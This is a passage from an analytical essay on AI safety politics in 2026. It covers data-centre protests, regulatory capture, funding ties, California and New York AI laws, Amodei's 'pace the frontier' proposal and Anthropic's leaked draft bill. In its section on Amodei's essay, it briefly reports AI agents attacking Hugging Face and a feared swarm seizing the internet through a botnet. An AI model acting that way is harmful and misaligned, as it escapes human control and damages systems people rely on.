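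Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field. She argued that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, a group that specialises in AI safety can make civil rights work on AI harder even if it never criticises that work.

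### Humans First

CAIS's guide did not mention electricity, but in 2026 CAIS helped create a group that organises protests against data centres. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, in January two CAIS staff members incorporated the organisation that became Humans First. CAIS lent it an undisclosed sum, which it had not repaid by August. Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with left and right wings, but in April it became a conservative organisation led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

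On 18 July Humans First held a day of protest against what it called the "unchecked expansion of AI data centers", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* lists the organisers' demands, including openness about new projects, protection of local resources and well-paid union jobs. Some events were small, such as the one in Atlanta, which drew about a dozen people.

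*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, called Humans First a fake grassroots movement set up by effective altruists. Transformer reported that CAIS did found Humans First, and that CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving by early 2024. Transformer discloses that it also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Its reporter attended a protest of more than thirty people against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local residents had been opposing the data centre at council meetings before Humans First arrived, so their opposition did not start with AI safety campaigners.

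### The argument over broadening the movement

Some people in the AI safety community want many more alliances of this kind. Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First before leaving, told Transformer in the spring of 2026 that conversations about extinction among rich technologists would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thought concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would, and described them as symptoms of one disease, a small group of billionaires gathering power without guardrails. On this view, campaigners can address electricity bills and extinction risk together because the same companies are responsible for both.

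Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that campaigners who take up everyone's concerns will drop extinction, which he thinks should be their main one. He also thinks that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, can make poor policy. In his view, the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result.

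Leicht's first worry is that present-day harms will push extinction off the agenda, the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. Both fears assume that political attention is limited, and someone who accepts that assumption in one case can't easily reject it in the other.

Early evidence gave Leicht some support. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* pointed out that the bill never defined "safe". Sanders spoke at length about extinction when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Transformer concluded that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the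 coalition against AI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* also doubted that child-safety advocates, labour groups, opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction could unite, because they disagree about what the threat is.

Still, one law can sometimes serve more than one of these groups. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* describes a proposal in Utah to make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and risks to children, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. A limit on data centres could slow both the training of larger models and the growth in electricity demand. A treaty on superintelligence has no similar link to the wages of data workers.

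It is hard to tell whether campaigners have sincerely widened their concerns or borrowed popular ones, and the answer probably varies from person to person. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that his main concern is extinction, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". PauseAI's jobs campaign looks similar, since it ends in the same demand as its campaign on extinction. Others seem to hold both kinds of concern. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, divides the movement's worries into acute harms and long-term threats and treats both as part of the movement.

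Campaigners who take up a present-day harm to advance their case about extinction can still do some good. If they persuade a company to protect teenagers from its chatbot, the teenagers are safer whatever the motive. But they may abandon the people affected by that harm once the issue has served its purpose, or agree to drop those people's protections from a bill to save the provisions on catastrophic risk.

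The choice of new causes gives some support to the tactical reading. In 2026 campaigners took up jobs, children and data centres, all of which worry large numbers of American voters. FLI bought advertising in five states to reach these voters before the midterm elections. Content moderators in Nairobi cannot vote in those elections, and none of the three groups' pages in the table mentioned them. Critics had complained about the treatment of such workers since the week of the pause letter, three years before the campaigns widened.

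## Who gains from the warnings: funding, lobbying and legislation

Some critics suspect that the warnings end up benefiting AI companies, whatever subjects campaigners choose. This could happen in three ways, each of which would leave a different record.

If warnings about AI's dangers work as advertising, investors or customers would probably treat them as a reason to pay, and companies that issue them would probably raise money more easily than companies that don't. The warnings might also help company leaders take part in official rulemaking, which would show in witness lists, invitations and drafts of bills. Or they might lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In that case, large firms would probably lobby for those rules, the rules would apply to small firms as well, and some small firms would give up.

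### How a licence can protect the companies it regulates

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. It doesn't require bribery. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the dominant companies. The technology also changes quickly, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

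A licence is the usual example. Suppose a government requires every company that trains AI models to hold one, and the tests, auditors and lawyers cost $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for one with revenue of $40 million, which would probably close. If the large company keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it can recover the $20 million by gaining about $67 million in sales from rivals that have closed.

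Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million reverses the result, because only the large company then bears the cost. The small company will face it too if it grows past that threshold, but by then $20 million will be only 4% of its revenue. Whether a safety law protects incumbents therefore depends a great deal on which companies it covers.

Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping rules weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record the opinions of a small group and don't measure what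 companies achieved. But the experts' main fears differ from the popular story that companies want strict rules to keep out newcomers.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety techniques can help companies avoid oversight. A company that designs a test for its own models may persuade officials to adopt that test as the standard the models must meet.

Some evidence from outside AI counts against the popular story that AI companies seek regulation to shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades, though they have used existing rules to their advantage. It adds that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies all have reasons to want influence over an AI regulator. If the regulator protected lawyers from automation,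 for example, it would have been captured by lawyers rather than by an AI company such as OpenAI.

People who fear extinction from AI have disagreed about how much regulatory capture should worry them. In the comments on *ai regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader summarised the case for regulation as the view that rules often go wrong but doing nothing would be worse. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that he had seen little writing by supporters of such rules on how capture might increase the risk of extinction. A captured regulator could, for example, certify a dangerous model as safe.

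### Who pays for the campaigns

Elon Musk's $10 million donation in 2015 started the Future of Life Institute's research grants. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665.8 million. Buterin does not run an AI company, so most of the money from the institute's two best-known donors came from outside the AI industry.

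Musk's interests are harder to separate from the campaign. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the pause letter, so a pause might have helped him catch up with OpenAI. But this possible benefit is weak evidence about the motives of the other 30,000 signatories, or about whether the institute still takes his side. On a petition page for its *Pro Human Declaration*, the institute now accuses Musk and Sam Altman of "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated.

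Other ties involve Anthropic and OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

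Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that will probably go to AI safety. An organisation that hopes for a grant from them has a financial reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well. The OpenAI Foundation, which is also expected to fund safety work, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. Bristow and colleagues list such conflicts of interest among the ethics community's grievances, along with a belief that safety advocates were better organised and better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions.

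Campaigners and AI companies share donors and friends, so readers have reason to check whether the groups go easy on the companies. The groups' record of criticizing them is fairly good. Coefficient Giving has funded both the Center for AI Safety and Transformer, and both publicly attacked Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares.

Campaigners can also have a financial interest in the rules they promote. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored a Californian bill that would have required audits. By the time it was sponsoring the bill, he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing. After critics pointed this out in 2024, he said he would give up his shares in the company.

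### Three state laws

The bills themselves provide a better test than the donations, because companies had to decide whether to support them.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Campaign groups | AI companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of very large models that cost more than $100 million to train | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
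| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Encode co-sponsored it | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue above $500 million, after amendment | Encode supported it | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the softened version | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

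Encode is the youth group formerly called Encode Justice.

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three. It would have required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled, to hire outside auditors and to answer in court for certain catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests they did not expect such rules to protect them. Musk supported it, though he was also building a large model and would have had to comply.

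Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would hurt small companies indirectly. Many startups build on models that Meta and others release for anyone to modify, and a developer that feared liability for other people's modifications might stop releasing them. This objection is reasonable, and a revenue or cost threshold does not fully answer it. But Meta cited this effect on startups as a reason to oppose the bill, so the objection doesn't show that incumbents sought a law to keep startups out.

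The two laws that passed require much less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which several were already partly doing voluntarily. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The legislature had originally approved fines of up to $10 million. These laws look more like the weak regulation that Wei and Ezell's interviewees feared than a barrier to newcomers.

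Anthropic may have supported SB 53 because it wanted safer AI, because it wanted the law to require rivals to do what it already did voluntarily, or both. A rule that forces careless companies to copy a careful one can benefit the public as well as the careful company. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is also mixed. It asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, and gave only guarded approval after legislators had made many of them.

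Campaigners and OpenAI were openly hostile to each other by the time SB 53 passed. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI that demanded, among other things, his private communications about the bill. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. It suspected that the campaigners were serving another AI company.

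The two sides had also lobbied for opposing rules in Europe. The Future of Life Institute successfully pressed the European Union to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 in its AI Act. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials not to treat those systems as high-risk by default.

### Election spending

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. It opposes state AI laws and favours a lighter national standard. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates.

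In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. That was less than a fifth of what Leading the Future had announced. Critics can still say that Anthropic was buying influence, but much more of the industry's money went to stopping the kind of rules they say the warnings were designed to produce.

Brockman gave in his own name, so his donations do not prove what OpenAI's policy is. But they are hard to reconcile with the argument that OpenAI's leaders promote fear to obtain strict regulation.

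### Access to government

Altman's appearance before a Senate committee in May 2023 is the best evidence for the popular story that AI companies warn of danger to win rules that protect their market. He told senators that AI could go very wrong and proposed an agency to license the most capable models, though he suggested exempting smaller companies and open-source projects. Two years later he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licensing to protect its market, Altman dropped the idea when the company was larger and better able to afford a licence. The change also shows that a company's warnings are a poor guide to the policies it will support.

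The warnings do not seem to have been necessary for gaining access to lawmakers. Mark Zuckerberg and Deborah Raji both attended the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's closed forums on AI in September 2023, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement and Raji was a critic of the extinction warnings. Schumer invited the Future of Life Institute to a later forum. The warnings probably made more difference for a small nonprofit than for an executive of a very large company, who would be invited anyway.

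By 2026 the federal government had something close to a licensing system for AI models, though Congress had not passed one. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the government came to license models in practice. An executive order in June created a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of another model at the government's request.

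Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings, lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best products, a poor result if the warnings were meant to increase its profits. Over a longer period, however, an informal system could suit incumbents very well. A company with dozens of former officials on its staff can find out what the government wants and negotiate, while a startup may not know whom to call and has no published threshold to exempt it. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally.

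### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of systems might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

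His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

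The agreement between companies deserves the most suspicion. Competitors who jointly decide how fast to improve their products are behaving like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also writes that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sceptic can read that as a proposal to preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei thinks it makes the plan workable, because no company will slow down alone if others can overtake it.

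In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He is especially critical of the evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments make them, and without that compulsion he expects AI evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until its collapse. He also argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

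This objection is strong against voluntary evaluation but weaker against the plan as a whole, since Amodei wants governments to make the access mandatory. A law could also set the evaluators' pay and limit their freedom to take jobs at the companies they inspect. Karpf prefers tougher enforcement by existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, but a legislature could still adopt these rules as well.

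The blogger Rod Trent was harsher, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) and writing that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". But he also reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours. They would have had little reason to welcome a moat that protected only Anthropic. They may have expected a shared advantage over smaller companies, or may have thought that agreeing with an essay had no downside for them.

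Campaigners, by contrast, complained that Amodei did not want to stop. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. In November, Amodei (2026) again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Campaigners would have to see the wording to know whether he meant strict speed limits, which would restrict Anthropic far more than any state law has, or loose ones, which might never restrict it.

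### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a law, which the company had not chosen to make public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic's representatives had been showing the draft to members of Congress.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The law would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights.

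*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates compared the leaked bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the government but need no licence, and the company they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

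In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in Transformer, Hashim (2026) argued that the company's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought business interests were winning over safety, and feared that passing a weak law while Congress was paying attention would prevent a stronger one later.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that legislators had asked to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the company had sent the text to only a few offices, and that the text did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. The company also promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and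 Troubling* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but said that offering this one as a starting point was a very bad sign.

Cimino's account fits what *Law Proofing the Future* describes. Legislators who lacked the expertise to write a bill turned to a company that had it, and the company's draft was less strict on it than the bill already before Congress. This is good evidence that an AI company known for its warnings had access to lawmakers and used it in its own interest. There is no sign of a barrier to small competitors, though, because evaluators who need no licence and compete on price would be cheap for everyone.

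The campaigners' reaction to the leaked draft matters as much as the draft itself. The most detailed attacks came from people who share Amodei's fear of losing control of AI, which suggests that the campaigners and Anthropic were not working together. If they had been, the leak should have embarrassed both.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

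According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic was presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages. It also complained that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

The signatories come from different sides of the AI debate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for work on AI accountability. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. So did Geoffrey Irving, although Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)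 reports that there were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of consolidating power and recklessly trying to build self-improving AI, and the statement's website describes Anthropic's rivals as racing to do the same. Those rivals would certainly welcome such a statement, and someone determined to find a corporate motive could still point to Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who signed it, and to Hendrycks, who has advised xAI for a token salary.

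The campaigners were now making a charge their critics had made against them, that talk of danger helps to sell AI. Amodei has provided some evidence for it. In the second part of his essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He thinks this is good because it pushes other companies to adopt the same practice, but it also means that a reputation for taking the danger seriously has commercial value.

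The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, and the Associated Press reported that the stock rose 17% on its first day. These results don't show whether the warnings helped, because Anthropic also had one of the most capable models in the world and fast-growing sales, which would attract investors even without warnings about extinction.

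### Scott Alexander's reply

In his October 2026 essay, published the day before Politico's leak, Alexander gives three reasons for calling it "clearly false" that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, distract the public or get favourable rules.

**Independent experts are worried too.** Besides the survey of AI researchers, Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company. He also names people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up more. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. He would have a good reason to predict doom if that were the best way to raise money.

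This refutes the claim that only people with something to sell believe in the danger. It doesn't quite establish Alexander's stronger claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, because he doesn't compare the two groups' answers. People who resign in protest are also, by definition, unusually worried.

**Amodei and Altman were worried about AI before they co-founded AI companies.** Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he described his fear of a race between laboratories and his hope of getting them to cooperate, much as he did in 2026. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded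 OpenAI that December.

It would be strange to start a marketing campaign years before having a product, so the early warnings are very good evidence that the leaders' belief came first. However, Altman reversed his opinion of licensing between 2023 and 2025 without a similar change in what he said about extinction, and Anthropic kept warning about self-improvement after dropping its promise to pause. Investors who have paid for data centres expect a return, and they can change a company's policies without changing its founder's mind. Karpf can therefore accept everything Alexander says about Amodei's past and still distrust his plan.

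One objection to the claim that AI companies use warnings to win strict rules that keep out competitors is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and the record gives this objection a good deal of support. Companies that wanted such rules would not have fought SB 1047, and their executives and investors would not have put more than $100 million into defeating such rules at elections. Warnings also carry legal risks. People have begun suing AI companies over loss of control, and a company that predicted an accident will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. In the summer of 2026, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market.

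Alexander's evidence is mostly about motives, whereas critics such as Karpf and Serazio argue about the warnings' effects and don't claim that there is a conspiracy. A company can profit from the warnings, even at another company's expense, without conspiring. Some of the effects these critics describe are better supported than others. Nobody has shown that safety laws have closed a small AI company, and the laws passed so far exempt small companies from most of their requirements. There is much better evidence that Anthropic has helped draft the rules that apply to it.

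Campaigners may have unintentionally helped Anthropic. The more people fear AI, the more a reputation for safety is worth. For years Anthropic had the best safety reputation of the large AI companies, partly because people in the AI safety community worked there, invested in it and recommended it to each other. The MisAnthropic Statement was an attempt to take that reputation away.
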